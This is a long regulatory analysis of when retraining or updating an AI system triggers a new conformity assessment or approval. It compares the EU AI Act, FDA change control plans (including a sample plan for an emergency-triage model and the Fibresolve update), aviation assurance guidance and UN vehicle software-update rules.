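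Few systems fall under point 4.7. According to the European Parliament and Council, biometric systems are currently the only listed use for which the Act involves notified bodies. For products such as medical devices, the amended Article 43(3) applies several parts of Annex VII, including the rules on the quality system and access to data, but it does not list point 4.7. The triage company would therefore look to its own sector's law, the EU's Medical Device Regulation, where Annex IX gives the notified body a similar choice between a supplement and a new assessment.

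For the listed uses in which providers assess their own systems, the provider also decides alone whether retraining is a substantial modification. A market authority may disagree later, but by then the new version may have been in use for months. An unclear threshold matters most for these systems because the provider benefits from a lenient reading and nobody else checks that reading before release.

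### The default rule for medical devices in the United States

In the US, section 807.81 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers devices with 510(k) clearance. The company needs a new submission before it sells a version with a major change in intended use, or with a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, such as a significant change in design. The company first decides for itself whether a change requires a new submission, but the FDA can later conclude that the decision was wrong.

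The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness instead of a comparison with an existing product. Under section 814.39, the manufacturer generally needs FDA approval of a supplement before making a change that affects safety or effectiveness. The rule's examples include new indications for use and changes in performance or design specifications. The effect does not have to be significant, so the rule covers smaller changes than the 510(k) rule does. If a change does not affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer can make it without a supplement and then include it in a periodic report to the FDA.

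Suppose the triage model has 510(k) clearance in the United States. Version 2 is as accurate as version 1 overall, but makes fewer errors with younger adults and more with people over 85. A missed emergency can be fatal, so the retraining could significantly affect safety, and the company should expect to need a new 510(k). If the company had retrained the model only to correct the wording of an on-screen explanation, and a comparison showed that every urgency level stayed the same, it would have a good case for not submitting one.

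The American test depends on how the retraining affects the device, whereas the European test starts with what the provider foresaw. To avoid a new submission, a US manufacturer needs a change plan authorised by the FDA and must keep the retraining within it. Mentioning future retraining in the original application is not enough. The European rules set fewer requirements for the form of the plan, but a provider that relies on them can be less certain that an authority will agree.

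### Five changes to a recruitment system

CERRE illustrates the EU test with a hypothetical retailer that buys a system for screening job applications. The vendor had it assessed for ranking applicants against a set profile for entry-level retail jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, gives it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds video analysis of candidates. If the first assessment did not anticipate these changes, they are likely to be a substantial modification, because the purpose now includes a second listed use and the new data and video function bring risks that nobody assessed. The retailer may also take on the duties of a provider by making these changes.

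The answer is less clear if the retailer adds no data or functions but uses the system for every job it advertises. Recruitment remains the listed use, and CERRE regards expansion within one listed use as ambiguous. But the vendor specified entry-level retail jobs, and the legal definition of purpose includes the specific context of use. The qualities that predict a good shop assistant may not predict a good accountant. However, Article 3(23) requires a change to the AI system, and the retailer has changed only where it applies the system. A court might therefore see this as use outside the vendor's instructions and not as a modification. Either way, the original assessment provides no evidence that the system can rank accountants.

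In another variant, HR periodically retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications without changing its purpose. If the vendor's assessment provided for this retraining and set limits, the retailer fairly clearly needs no new assessment while results stay within them. Without such a plan, the answer depends on how retraining changes the results. CERRE mentions that performance may shift slightly across demographic groups. Suppose the old model shortlisted 32 of every 100 qualified men and 30 of every 100 qualified women, and the retrained one shortlists 33 and 27. The gap has grown from two percentage points to six, but the Act sets no figure at which such a change begins to affect compliance. The exception for learning systems probably doesn't apply, because HR staff start the retraining and the model does not adapt automatically.

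HR might instead lower the cut-off for the shortlist and change the scoring weights, which set how much criteria such as experience count in the ranking. Changing these weights does not alter the model's learned parameters. The vendor supplied the controls, so it must have expected customers to use them, but it may not have assessed every possible setting. A lower cut-off may do little harm because it sends more applicants to a human recruiter, whereas giving more weight to unbroken employment could lower the ranking of people who took parental leave. The retailer has a strong argument that the change was foreseen in the first assessment if the vendor tested the permitted range, but a weak one if the controls accept any value. CERRE leaves this case open and wants official guidance on it.

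The case for a new assessment is strongest in the last variant, where the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. In CERRE's example, this significantly affects the system's predictive accuracy, which is one of the legal requirements. The change is therefore a substantial modification unless it was foreseen in the first assessment. A vendor may not be able to foresee much about a model that does not yet exist. It could commit in advance to tests that any replacement must pass, but it could not describe the new model's training data or typical errors. The exception for learning systems also fits poorly, since replacing a model is not learning in use.

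### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold can keep a faulty model in use. Suppose the triage company discovers that version 1 often underrates heart attacks in women, and retraining fixes the problem within a month. If the new assessment takes another six months, hospitals will keep using the faulty version until it is finished. A company that expects this delay may also postpone small repairs until it has enough of them to justify an assessment. CERRE warns against reading the definition so broadly that it discourages providers and deployers from improving their systems. It recommends that routine updates normally fall outside the definition, and notes that providers have to monitor their products after sale in any case.

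A high threshold allows small changes to add up. If each quarterly update lowers the triage model's sensitivity for patients over 85 by half a percentage point, no single update looks serious. After ten updates, the model catches five fewer of every 100 emergencies in that group than the version the notified body assessed.

Comparing each update with the assessed version instead of the previous one solves part of this problem. The tenth update would then show a loss of five points, not half a point. The Act's wording partly supports this approach, because the definition refers to the first conformity assessment and the purpose assessed there. But the definition also refers to "a change" in the singular, so a provider could argue that it needs to judge only the latest update, and that it judged the nine earlier ones when it released them.

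CERRE suggests a periodic review to check whether updates that are each too small to count alone add up to a substantial modification. Everyday development could continue between reviews. The proposal doesn't specify how often to hold a review or who would carry it out. CERRE says only that the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises parts of the Act, could consider the proposal.

The review would add to the cost of compliance, as CERRE acknowledges, though it does not estimate by how much. At a minimum, the triage company would have to keep version 1 working, run it and the current version on the same recent patients, and document the differences by patient group. This would be fairly cheap for a company that already makes such comparisons at each release. It would cost much more if a notified body had to examine the results each time, or if the company had discarded the old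 version.

Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that provided support or input for the paper's series. Corporate members, regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups could discuss drafts. CERRE says that the research was academically independent and that the members are not responsible for its content. The recommendation to leave routine changes alone deserves some caution because it would benefit companies that update their software constantly. But the paper also proposes a review that would give those companies extra work, which makes it harder to dismiss as a statement of what industry wants.

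The threshold and the review address different risks. A single retraining can do serious damage, as the language-model experiments showed, and a review a year later would be too late to prevent it. A lenient threshold for individual updates is therefore reasonable only if the provider tests each update before release, including for properties it did not mean to change.

### What official guidance and the 2026 amendment settle

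The Commission has a legal duty to clarify these questions, because it must develop guidelines on the practical implementation of the rules on substantial modification (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*). The draft guidelines it published on 19 May 2026 cover a different subject, high-risk classification. Other guidelines are to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Schnurr's CERRE paper, *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, describes the AI Office as still developing the guidance on substantial modification. There was no sign of published guidelines on the subject by early October 2026.

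CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count, and that they also cover changes outside the model, such as new tools, weaker output filters or less human oversight. Existing EU guidance on medical-device software already has such lists, with worked examples and a flowchart. Another precedent is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, the test is whether a software update introduces risks that the original risk assessment did not anticipate. This method would carry over to AI more easily than the thresholds, because the AI Act also protects against harms such as discrimination.

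The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, left the dispute unresolved because it did not change Articles 3(23) and 43(4) or Annex VII. It changed the starting dates and replaced Article 43(3), the paragraph on AI in regulated products. It also made the AI Office responsible for assessing certain high-risk systems that need outside assessment, where the same company or group develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The Office must entrust this work to notified bodies acting on the Commission's behalf. Further change is possible because, as CERRE notes, the EU is revising the general product rules from which the AI Act took its idea of substantial modification.

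## Getting retraining approved in advance

In the United States, a company that expects to retrain its model can avoid repeated submissions by asking the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan with the product. The plan describes the intended changes and the tests that every new version must pass. Plans are optional, and a company without one follows the ordinary rules for each change.

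### The law and the guidance

Congress created these plans in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. For a plan covering a device with 510(k) clearance, the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, and to remain substantially equivalent to its predicate, the older product the company compared it with. Because of the first requirement, the triage company can't get a weak version 1 onto the market by promising a better version 2.

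Section 515C also restricts the use of updated versions as predicates. If the triage model has reached version 10 under its plan, a competitor seeking 510(k) clearance for a similar product has to compare it with version 1, the only version the FDA reviewed. Without this rule, small losses in performance that one plan allowed could become part of the baseline for the next company's product.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August, gives the practical detail for AI devices that reach the market through 510(k), premarket approval, or De Novo, the route for new kinds of device with no predicate. It replaced a 2024 edition with the same title. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) lists the same four subjects for the testing protocol as the 2024 edition. Neither edition is binding, so a manufacturer may use another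 approach that satisfies the law. But manufacturers have a strong practical reason to follow the recommended structure, because FDA reviewers decide whether a plan is acceptable.

### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the changes. In a January 2025 webinar on the earlier edition, FDA staff advised manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, and only changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The description must also state whether the changes are made automatically or by hand, and whether every customer gets the same version or some sites get their own.

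FDA staff named three types of change to AI devices that are suitable for advance approval. The triage company could plan to improve accuracy by retraining on new data from the same kind of patients. It could plan to accept the same readings from a new source, such as another brand of monitor. It could also plan to offer the model specifically for a subgroup of its existing patients, such as people on dialysis, once it had enough data on them.

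The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test each change. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, describes what the FDA expects on four subjects:

- Data: how the company will obtain the data for training, for choosing settings and for testing. The test data must be independent of the rest and come from several sites that represent the intended patients.
- Retraining: what the retraining is meant to achieve, what changes in the model, and what triggers it.
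- Evaluation: the tests and the acceptance criteria, which the company fixes in advance. It tests each change separately and then all of them together.
- Release: how the company will install the update, inform and train users, revise the labelling and monitor the product afterwards.

A table in the plan should link every proposed change to the methods that apply to it, so that gaps are easy to see. For example, if the triage company lists a new brand of monitor as a planned change but has no test for readings from that monitor, the table will have an empty cell.

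The manufacturer's impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of the changes, including the risk of bias. It compares the original device with a version containing each change alone, then considers the combined effect, because individually tolerable losses may add up to an intolerable one. The assessment also covers the rest of the device, since a retrained model might, for example, send more alerts than the display was designed to handle.

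### Changes a plan may not cover

Every planned change must stay within the device's intended use. It should generally also stay within the indications for use, which are the conditions and patients the company offers the device for. The FDA may accept an exception, such as compatibility with an additional device. The triage company therefore can't use a plan to extend its model to children or to decisions about who can go home.

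FDA staff illustrated which changes a plan covers with the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers and is packaged with an imaging drug. The system's plan allows retraining to make detection faster, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The retrained system processes images 20% faster, and its accuracy is statistically equivalent to the original's, so the manufacturer can release it. Releasing a version for use with a different dose of the drug would need a new submission, because that change is not in the plan and could significantly affect safety.

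The FDA doesn't rule out automatic updates, but its staff said that they add complexity and suggested setting limits on them. The agency judges each plan by the benefits and risks of the particular device, so it may accept a change for one product but not for another. Baumhardt says that the FDA may refuse to clear a plan if the manufacturer has a record of breaking the rules on quality systems. That makes sense, because under a plan the manufacturer does the checking that the FDA would otherwise do. If a plan has faults that the company can't resolve during the review, the FDA may still authorise the device once the company withdraws the plan.

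### When an update fails or the plan changes

Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to check that the plan lists the change and that it has followed the plan's methods and met the plan's performance requirements. If so, it records its analysis and releases the update. Otherwise, the ordinary rules on device changes apply, and FDA staff expect most such updates to need a new submission.

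As Baumhardt describes the guidance, a manufacturer may repeat a failed test if it can resolve the failure or finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan, such as a corrupted file of test images. It must commit to recording any "unresolvable failure" and to not releasing the change. Retesting is reasonable when the testing itself was faulty, but allowing it gives the manufacturer some discretion over which failures count.

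Releasing an update that departs from the plan can be illegal. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) warn in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that failing to follow the plan can make a device adulterated or misbranded, legal categories of products that companies may not sell. The FDA can respond by seizing the product or seeking a court order.

If an update fails to meet a limit in the plan, the company generally has to submit a revised plan to the FDA and get it authorised before loosening that limit. A device has only one authorised plan at a time, which the FDA's authorisation letter identifies by title and version number. The plan is tied to the version of the device that the FDA authorised it with. If the triage company makes a major change outside the plan, it needs a new submission for the device and must include the plan again if it wants to keep one.

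Hospitals can see part of the plan. The FDA recommends that the public summary of its decision describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements. The labelling should state that the device has a plan and, after each update, describe what changed and how the current version performs.

### A sample plan for the triage model

A short plan for the triage model might contain the following terms. All the figures are invented.

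1. Change covered: The company retrains the existing model on newer records of adults in emergency departments. The inputs, the model's structure and the fixed oxygen rule stay the same. Staff start each retraining by hand, and every hospital gets the same version.
2. Trigger: Every three months, the company checks the model on recent patients whose outcomes it knows. It retrains if the share of emergencies caught in any age group is at least three percentage points below version 1's original result, and otherwise once a year.
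3. Training data: The records come from at least six hospitals, and doctors who have reviewed each case assign the correct urgency level. No patient in a test set may appear in the training data.
4. Frozen test set: The company tests every candidate on the same 20,000 past patients from four other hospitals. Of these patients, 2,000 had emergencies. The training team never sees results for individual patients.
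5. Recent test set: The company also runs the candidate and the version in use on 5,000 patients from the past year. The candidate must catch at least as many emergencies as the version in use, with no more false alarms.
6. Acceptance limits: The candidate must meet every limit in the table below.
7. Stopping: If a candidate fails, the company may correct the cause and test one more. If that one fails too, the company records both failures and stops. If the version in use is also performing badly on recent patients, the company warns hospitals and tells the FDA.
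8. Release: Hospitals get the results for each patient group 30 days before the update. The company keeps the previous version ready to restore.

| Patients in the frozen test set | Version 1 | Limit for a new version |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 emergencies | 1,800 caught (90%) | At least 1,800 (90%) |
| 1,000 emergencies, under 75 | 920 caught (92%) | At least 910 (91%) |
| 600 emergencies, aged 75 to 84 | 540 caught (90%) | At least 534 (89%) |
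| 400 emergencies, aged 85 or over | 340 caught (85%) | At least 336 (84%) |
| 1,000 emergencies, women | 890 caught (89%) | At least 880 (88%) |
| 1,000 emergencies, men | 910 caught (91%) | At least 900 (90%) |
| 18,000 patients without an emergency | 1,800 false alarms (10%) | At most 1,980 (11%) |

Every new version is held to limits set relative to version 1, so small losses can't add up from one release to the next. The limit on false alarms is needed because a model could catch more emergencies simply by rating nearly everyone as urgent. A real plan would also have to specify how much statistical uncertainty it allows, since a difference of four patients in 400 can easily be due to chance.

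Suppose the first candidate catches 1,824 emergencies, 24 more than version 1, but only 330 of the 400 in patients aged 85 or over. It still fails, despite the overall improvement. The company might find that the new records included few patients of that age, add more of them, and test a second candidate. It could also submit the first candidate to the FDA in the ordinary way and argue that the gain outweighs the loss, a decision the plan doesn't let the company make by itself.

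The plan allows only two candidates because a company that can retest without limit will eventually get a weak version through by luck. But this cap can leave hospitals with an old version that has become less accurate, so the plan requires a warning in that case.

A frozen test set makes versions easy to compare, but its patients will resemble current ones less and less. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which the company builds a new test set from old and new data each time it retrains the model. This keeps the test up to date, but a higher score may only mean that the new cases are easier. Under the sample plan, the company uses both kinds of test set and runs the old and new versions of the model on the recent one, to separate improvement in the model from easier cases.

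The impact assessment for this plan would also have to address patients who were correctly rated urgent but did well because they were treated early, which makes the rating look like a false alarm. Having doctors assign the urgency levels reduces the risk of training on such errors, but the doctors also know how each case turned out, which could influence their ratings.

### The Fibresolve update

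Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs, from CT scans. The FDA authorised it in 2024 through the De Novo route, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the update from version 1 to version 2 under that plan. The evaluation is not independent, because at least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

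Version 1 used only the CT images. Version 2 keeps that model and adds a second one of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath). The software combines the outputs of the two models, or uses version 1 alone if any of the three extra inputs is missing. The second model was trained on data from the same group of patients as version 1.

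The researchers ran both versions on 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom had IPF. Specialists had settled each diagnosis in a joint discussion, with lung tissue available for 94.7% of the patients. The most relevant subgroup is the 137 patients with thin-slice diagnostic scans, the type of image Fibresolve is intended for.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) |
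| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) |
| Sensitivity, 137 thin-slice scans | 55.0% (22 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Specificity, 137 thin-slice scans | 82.5% (80 of 97) | 84.5% (82 of 97) |

In the thin-slice group, version 2 caught one more patient with IPF and raised two fewer false alarms. Across all 300 patients, the two versions disagreed on ten, and judging from the counts, version 2 was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers also call the improvement modest and not statistically significant.

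Under the plan, however, version 2 only had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity and be no more than ten percentage points below version 1 on either measure. It passed easily, and its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher than version 1's (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). But the ten-point margin is generous for a device that catches 41% of cases, because a ten-point drop would mean missing about a quarter of the patients it used to catch. The margin made no difference to this update, but it could allow a noticeably worse one to pass.

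The evidence on subgroups is weaker. The plan required the company to confirm before release that version 2 was not inferior to the previous version in subgroups. Yet Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call their subgroup comparisons exploratory and say that they can't support claims about particular groups. The samples seem too small to confirm what the plan required. In patients with well-preserved lung function, both versions caught only 11.8% of cases, so the update did not improve detection of the mildest disease.

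The study that supported version 1's authorisation used the same 300 patients. Using them again shows the effect of the update clearly, because nothing else differs between the two results. But registries and trials collected these cases between 2005 and 2018, and 85.7% of the patients were white, so the results are weaker evidence of how version 2 will perform in today's hospitals. IMVARIA also knew how version 1 had performed on these patients before it developed version 2. Developers in this field commonly rely on past cases. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that only about 10% of the public summaries for FDA-authorised AI devices describe a prospective test, which follows patients forward from the start of the study.

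### How many devices have a plan

By the end of 2024, the FDA had authorised 1,016 AI devices, and Carvalho and colleagues counted 15 that had a change plan, about 1.5%. Section 515C also covers devices without AI, and they counted 53 devices with plans in total. At the FDA webinar a few weeks later, staff said that most of the submissions with plans that the agency had reviewed were for devices with machine learning, which is hard to reconcile with 15 out of 53. Some of those plans may have failed or still been under review, or the count of 15 may be too low.

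The count of plans is also old, and there appears to be no newer published one. The number of authorised AI devices had reached 1,247 by mid-2025, according to Li and colleagues, and has since passed 1,500. The low figure for 2024 may partly reflect timing, because the first final guidance came out only that December.

There doesn't seem to be a published breakdown of what the authorised plans cover either. The FDA's guidance gives six worked examples, including software for monitoring patients, assessing skin lesions, adjusting ventilators and checking the position of feeding tubes, but these are illustrations. An authorised plan can allow much more than routine retraining. Fibresolve's update, for example, added a new type of model and three new inputs.

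Manufacturers change their devices often. Carvalho and colleagues report 53,315 supplements for 1,678 devices with premarket approval, or about 32 per device. Approval can take more than a year for some AI devices. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from the surgical society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews would delay useful updates to surgical AI.

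### Plans outside the United States

In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published five joint principles for change plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life in mind. The sample plan for the triage model would probably fit these principles, but so would many looser ones, because the principles set no format or numerical limits. They also don't extend the FDA's authorisation of a plan to Canada or Britain.

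Carvalho and colleagues criticise the lack of guidance on how the EU AI Act's exception for planned changes works in practice, and contrast it with the FDA's approach. The triage company could put its American plan into its European technical file as a sensible precaution, but a European authority might not find the plan detailed enough.

An update may also count as a significant change under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and lead to a new assessment, as Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) point out in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*. The triage company could therefore satisfy the AI Act's exception and still need its notified body to assess the retrained model. Freyer and colleagues say the documentation and cost often lead manufacturers to keep their models fixed after release.

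In December 2025, the European Commission proposed letting manufacturers submit a change plan with their application, so that later changes within the plan would not need a new authorisation. The proposal would add these plans to Annex IX of the Medical Device Regulation. It was still going through the legislative process in late August 2026, and legislators could still revise, delay or drop it. Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but ask the Commission for guidance on how to use them and on what evidence manufacturers need for software changes outside them.

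### Changes that nobody foresaw

Freyer and colleagues object that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate when applying, and that developers of innovative AI often can't anticipate their changes. A plan can't cover a diagnostic model that keeps learning from whatever data arrive, or an AI system that consults a medical database whose contents keep changing. They add that US experience shows a plan is only as flexible as the regulator allows. The authors' affiliations include Philips, which makes medical devices and would benefit from more freedom to change them, but their description of what plans leave out is accurate.

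A defender of the plans can reply that this limit makes the plans safe. The FDA doesn't review each new version because it has already reviewed the tests that the version must pass. If the company can't say what kind of change it will make, nobody can check beforehand whether the tests suit that change. A plan for unspecified improvements would in effect let the company approve its own products.

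This reply is convincing for open-ended learning. It is also less restrictive than it may sound, because the company has to foresee only the kind of change and the right test, not the resulting model. IMVARIA did not need to know version 2's parameters when it applied for authorisation, and could not have known them.

The reply works less well for urgent repairs. If a new virus makes mild-looking symptoms dangerous, the triage company may need to retrain within weeks. Its frozen test set contains no patients with the virus, so a candidate could meet every limit in the plan and still misjudge those patients. The company could add a clause for new diseases to the plan, with rules for collecting and labelling the first few hundred cases, but the FDA wants specific changes that the company can verify and might well find the clause too vague. The company would then need a new submission when delay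 does the most harm. Faster review of unplanned changes would handle this better than broader plans, because someone outside the company would still examine the new evidence.

A developer can also foresee a change without foreseeing its effects. Developers who fine-tuned language models on harmless instructions knew exactly what they were changing, but the models still lost some of their safeguards. An authorised plan protects patients only from failures that its tests can detect. The sample plan measures missed emergencies by age and sex, so a new version that did worse for patients who speak little English could meet all the plan's limits and go on sale without a new review.

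## Where learning in use is blocked: aircraft, vehicles and machinery

Under a change plan, a medical-device company can release versions of its model that the regulator has never seen. Makers of aircraft and cars have less freedom. They can collect data from products in service and retrain a model at their own sites, but the product keeps a fixed version until the next one has passed its assessment. The main rules in these sectors don't ban continual learning by name, but aviation has no accepted method for showing that a system that keeps learning is safe, vehicle approval depends on knowing which software a car runs, and EU machinery law rules out learning that could create a hazard.

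### Learned and learning systems in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in 2024, separates "learned AI", which is locked before use, from "learning AI", which keeps learning in the aircraft.

Suppose an AI model finds the runway in camera images during an approach, but recordings from aircraft in service show that it often misses runways partly covered by snow. The designer can retrain it on those recordings, but the new version has to go through safety assurance, meaning the tests, analyses and documents that justify accepting the remaining risk. The FAA acknowledges that this requirement limits how often a designer can issue updates.

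If the model instead adjusted itself after every landing, the aircraft in a fleet would soon carry different models, and nobody could assess each one. An aircraft that mostly flew to one airport might learn a rule that worked only there. The FAA therefore thinks assurance would have to cover the learning process itself. It treats this as a research topic and says learning systems may need new regulations, for example on active monitoring or recurrent certification.

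Even a fixed model fits poorly into aviation's usual methods. Engineers normally trace each piece of software back to a requirement, but they can't do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA expects its general safety regulations to be adequate for learned systems, but not its existing software guidance. The evidence for a retrained model therefore has to come largely from testing.

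The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a standard to fill the gap. Their draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples with known answers. To limit risk, it excludes online learning, so training must end before deployment. The draft also goes no higher than assurance level C, the third most stringent of five, so it can't be used for functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. A runway model used for such a function would fall outside the standard even if its parameters never changed.

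The second issue of a concept paper by EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, covers models frozen at approval. The third issue, which EASA (2026) released as a proposal in June, adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present. A designer can use reinforcement learning in a simulator and then freeze the result, so this addition doesn't by itself permit learning in flight. EASA has also proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, which respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, a second proposal will apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation.

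None of these documents is binding:

| Document | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| FAA roadmap | A plan for developing methods, not a rule |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance that the agency can use in individual certification projects |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 03 | A proposal; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA specifications, NPA 2025-07 | A proposal; comments closed in March 2026 |
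| ARP6983 / ED-324 | A draft; EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026 as the target for publication |

The binding law is older and more general. It requires aircraft equipment to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard. Under section 21.93 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a design change is minor only if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. The designer of the runway model would struggle to argue that retraining was minor, since the purpose of retraining is to change which runways the system detects.

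### When a changed tool needs new evidence

The software used to build and test a model can also change. DO-330 is an industry standard for qualifying such tools, which means showing that a company can rely on their output when it seeks certification. It doesn't cover the model in the aircraft. The standard isn't law in itself, but aviation authorities accept it as one way of meeting their requirements.

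Suppose the runway company has a program that compares the model's answers with surveyed runway positions and marks each approach as a pass or a fail. An error in the program could let a bad model through. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes three cases under DO-330, drawing on earlier work by Pothon and colleagues:

- The company reuses the same version of the tool in the same environment, for the same requirements and at the same qualification level. It needs no new qualification.
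- Only the environment changes, for instance because the company moves the program to a new operating system. The old qualification stands if the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the tool's requirements still apply.
- The tool itself changes. The company has to requalify it, but an impact analysis determines which parts of the old evidence it must renew.

In the second case, the applicant must show that the environments are equivalent before it can rely on the old qualification.

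Zietsman adds that the answer depends on whether the change affects the relationship between the tool's output and the certification objective that the output supports, not on the size of the change. A complete redesign of the program's report might not affect that relationship, but adding one digit to raise the permitted position error from 3 metres to 30 would. This test fits a little awkwardly with the third case, where any change to the tool seems to require requalification. The two are compatible if the impact analysis can conclude that there is nothing to renew, though the company still has to do the analysis.

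Some tools are themselves AI models and may also be retrained. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a model draws runway outlines on training images and staff check every outline, the company may be able to retrain that model freely. If staff check only a sample, the company is relying on unchecked outlines, and the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

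### Software updates in road vehicles

In the EU, Japan and many other countries, an authority approves a vehicle type, and the manufacturer can then sell vehicles that match it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead.

Manufacturers that want type approval in a country that applies UN Regulation No. 156 must follow its rules for software updates. In the EU, the regulation has covered all new cars since July 2024. Its definition of software includes data as well as instructions, so learned parameters count.

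The regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's update process (the "software update management system"). The resulting certificate is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer needs procedures for deciding which cars can take an update, whether it affects an approved system, and which other systems depend on the one being changed. Checking those dependencies would help with the problem in CERRE's hospital, where one supplier's update changed the inputs to other suppliers' systems. In a car, a retrained pedestrian detector might detect people slightly later but with fewer false alarms, and the manufacturer would have to check how this affects emergency braking.

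The regulation also provides for a software identifier, the RXSWIN, where X is the number of the UN regulation covering the approved system. For each identifier, the manufacturer keeps a register of all the relevant software before and after an update, with data such as checksums to confirm that a copy is unaltered. An inspector can read the identifier from the car and look up what should be installed. If 200,000 cars each kept learning, they would soon have 200,000 different sets of parameters, which a single register entry could not describe. The regulation doesn't mention continual learning, but this record-keeping leaves little room for it in an approved system.

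The regulation for each system determines whether an update needs an extension of the approval. Under Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the manufacturer must notify the authority of every modification to the approved type. If the authority thinks a modification is unlikely to have an appreciable adverse effect, it can revise the file. If the modification calls for further inspections or tests, the authority treats it as an extension, and a bigger change may need a new approval. The identifier must change when the update leads to an extension or a new approval. It can stay the same after a revision, so two cars with the same identifier may have different parameters, and the register is a better record of them than the identifier.

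Newer rules on automated driving add duties after release. Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers systems that steer and brake while the driver remains responsible. It requires manufacturers to monitor these systems in use and report safety-critical events. A UN working party has drafted rules for automated driving systems in general, which were due for a vote in June 2026. A UN regulation takes at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one can't yet be binding. The draft would require an audited safety management system, monitoring in service, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe. A manufacturer that retrained its model would have to check whether that argument still held.

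### From fleet data to a new version

Suppose a manufacturer has sold 200,000 cars with an approved lane-keeping system that also controls speed on motorways. All figures in this example are invented. The cars save a short recording whenever the system brakes hard or the driver takes over, and upload it later. Staff notice from the recordings that the system sometimes brakes late for stationary vehicles at night. Cars in the fleet approach a stationary vehicle at night about 1,000 times a week, and the system brakes late in 20 of those cases.

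Engineers label the recordings, add others of ordinary night driving so that the model doesn't learn to brake for every light, and retrain it at the company's site. The cars on the road keep the approved version. The new version brakes late in 5 of 1,000 cases on recordings the engineers kept out of training.

The company then looks for side effects. The system covers 40 million kilometres a week across the fleet, so if retraining caused one false emergency stop per million kilometres, there would be 40 a week. A test drive of 500,000 kilometres would have about a 61% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company needs about 3 million kilometres. It could collect them by running the new version in the background on some customers' cars, where it processes the camera images but doesn't control the brakes. The company would have to assess installing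 this background software as an update too. A background test also can't show how the driver behind would react to a sudden stop.

Once it has the results, the company works out which approvals the update affects and notifies the authority. The authority asks for more tests and grants an extension. The company records the new parameters in its register, changes the identifier and sends the update to 2,000 cars before the rest. Regulation No. 156 requires that, if an over-the-air installation fails or is interrupted, the car can return to the previous version or enter a safe state. This rule does not cover a model that installs correctly but drives badly. Finding that problem depends on monitoring.

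If testing and approval take 12 weeks, the fleet brakes late 180 more times than with an immediate release. If the company had released the new version immediately and it did have the braking fault, there would have been 480 false emergency stops in those 12 weeks. The better choice depends on how likely retraining is to cause such a fault, how soon the company would notice it, and how severe each kind of error is. The company can't know how likely the fault is without testing. In the meantime, it could reduce the system's top speed at night, which needs its own assessment but has effects that are much easier to predict.

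The fixed version also makes it easier to investigate a crash, because the manufacturer knows which parameters the car was using. The manufacturer needs those parameters to run the images the car recorded through the same system and see what it did, and to check whether the new version would have done better.

### Self-evolving safety functions in machinery

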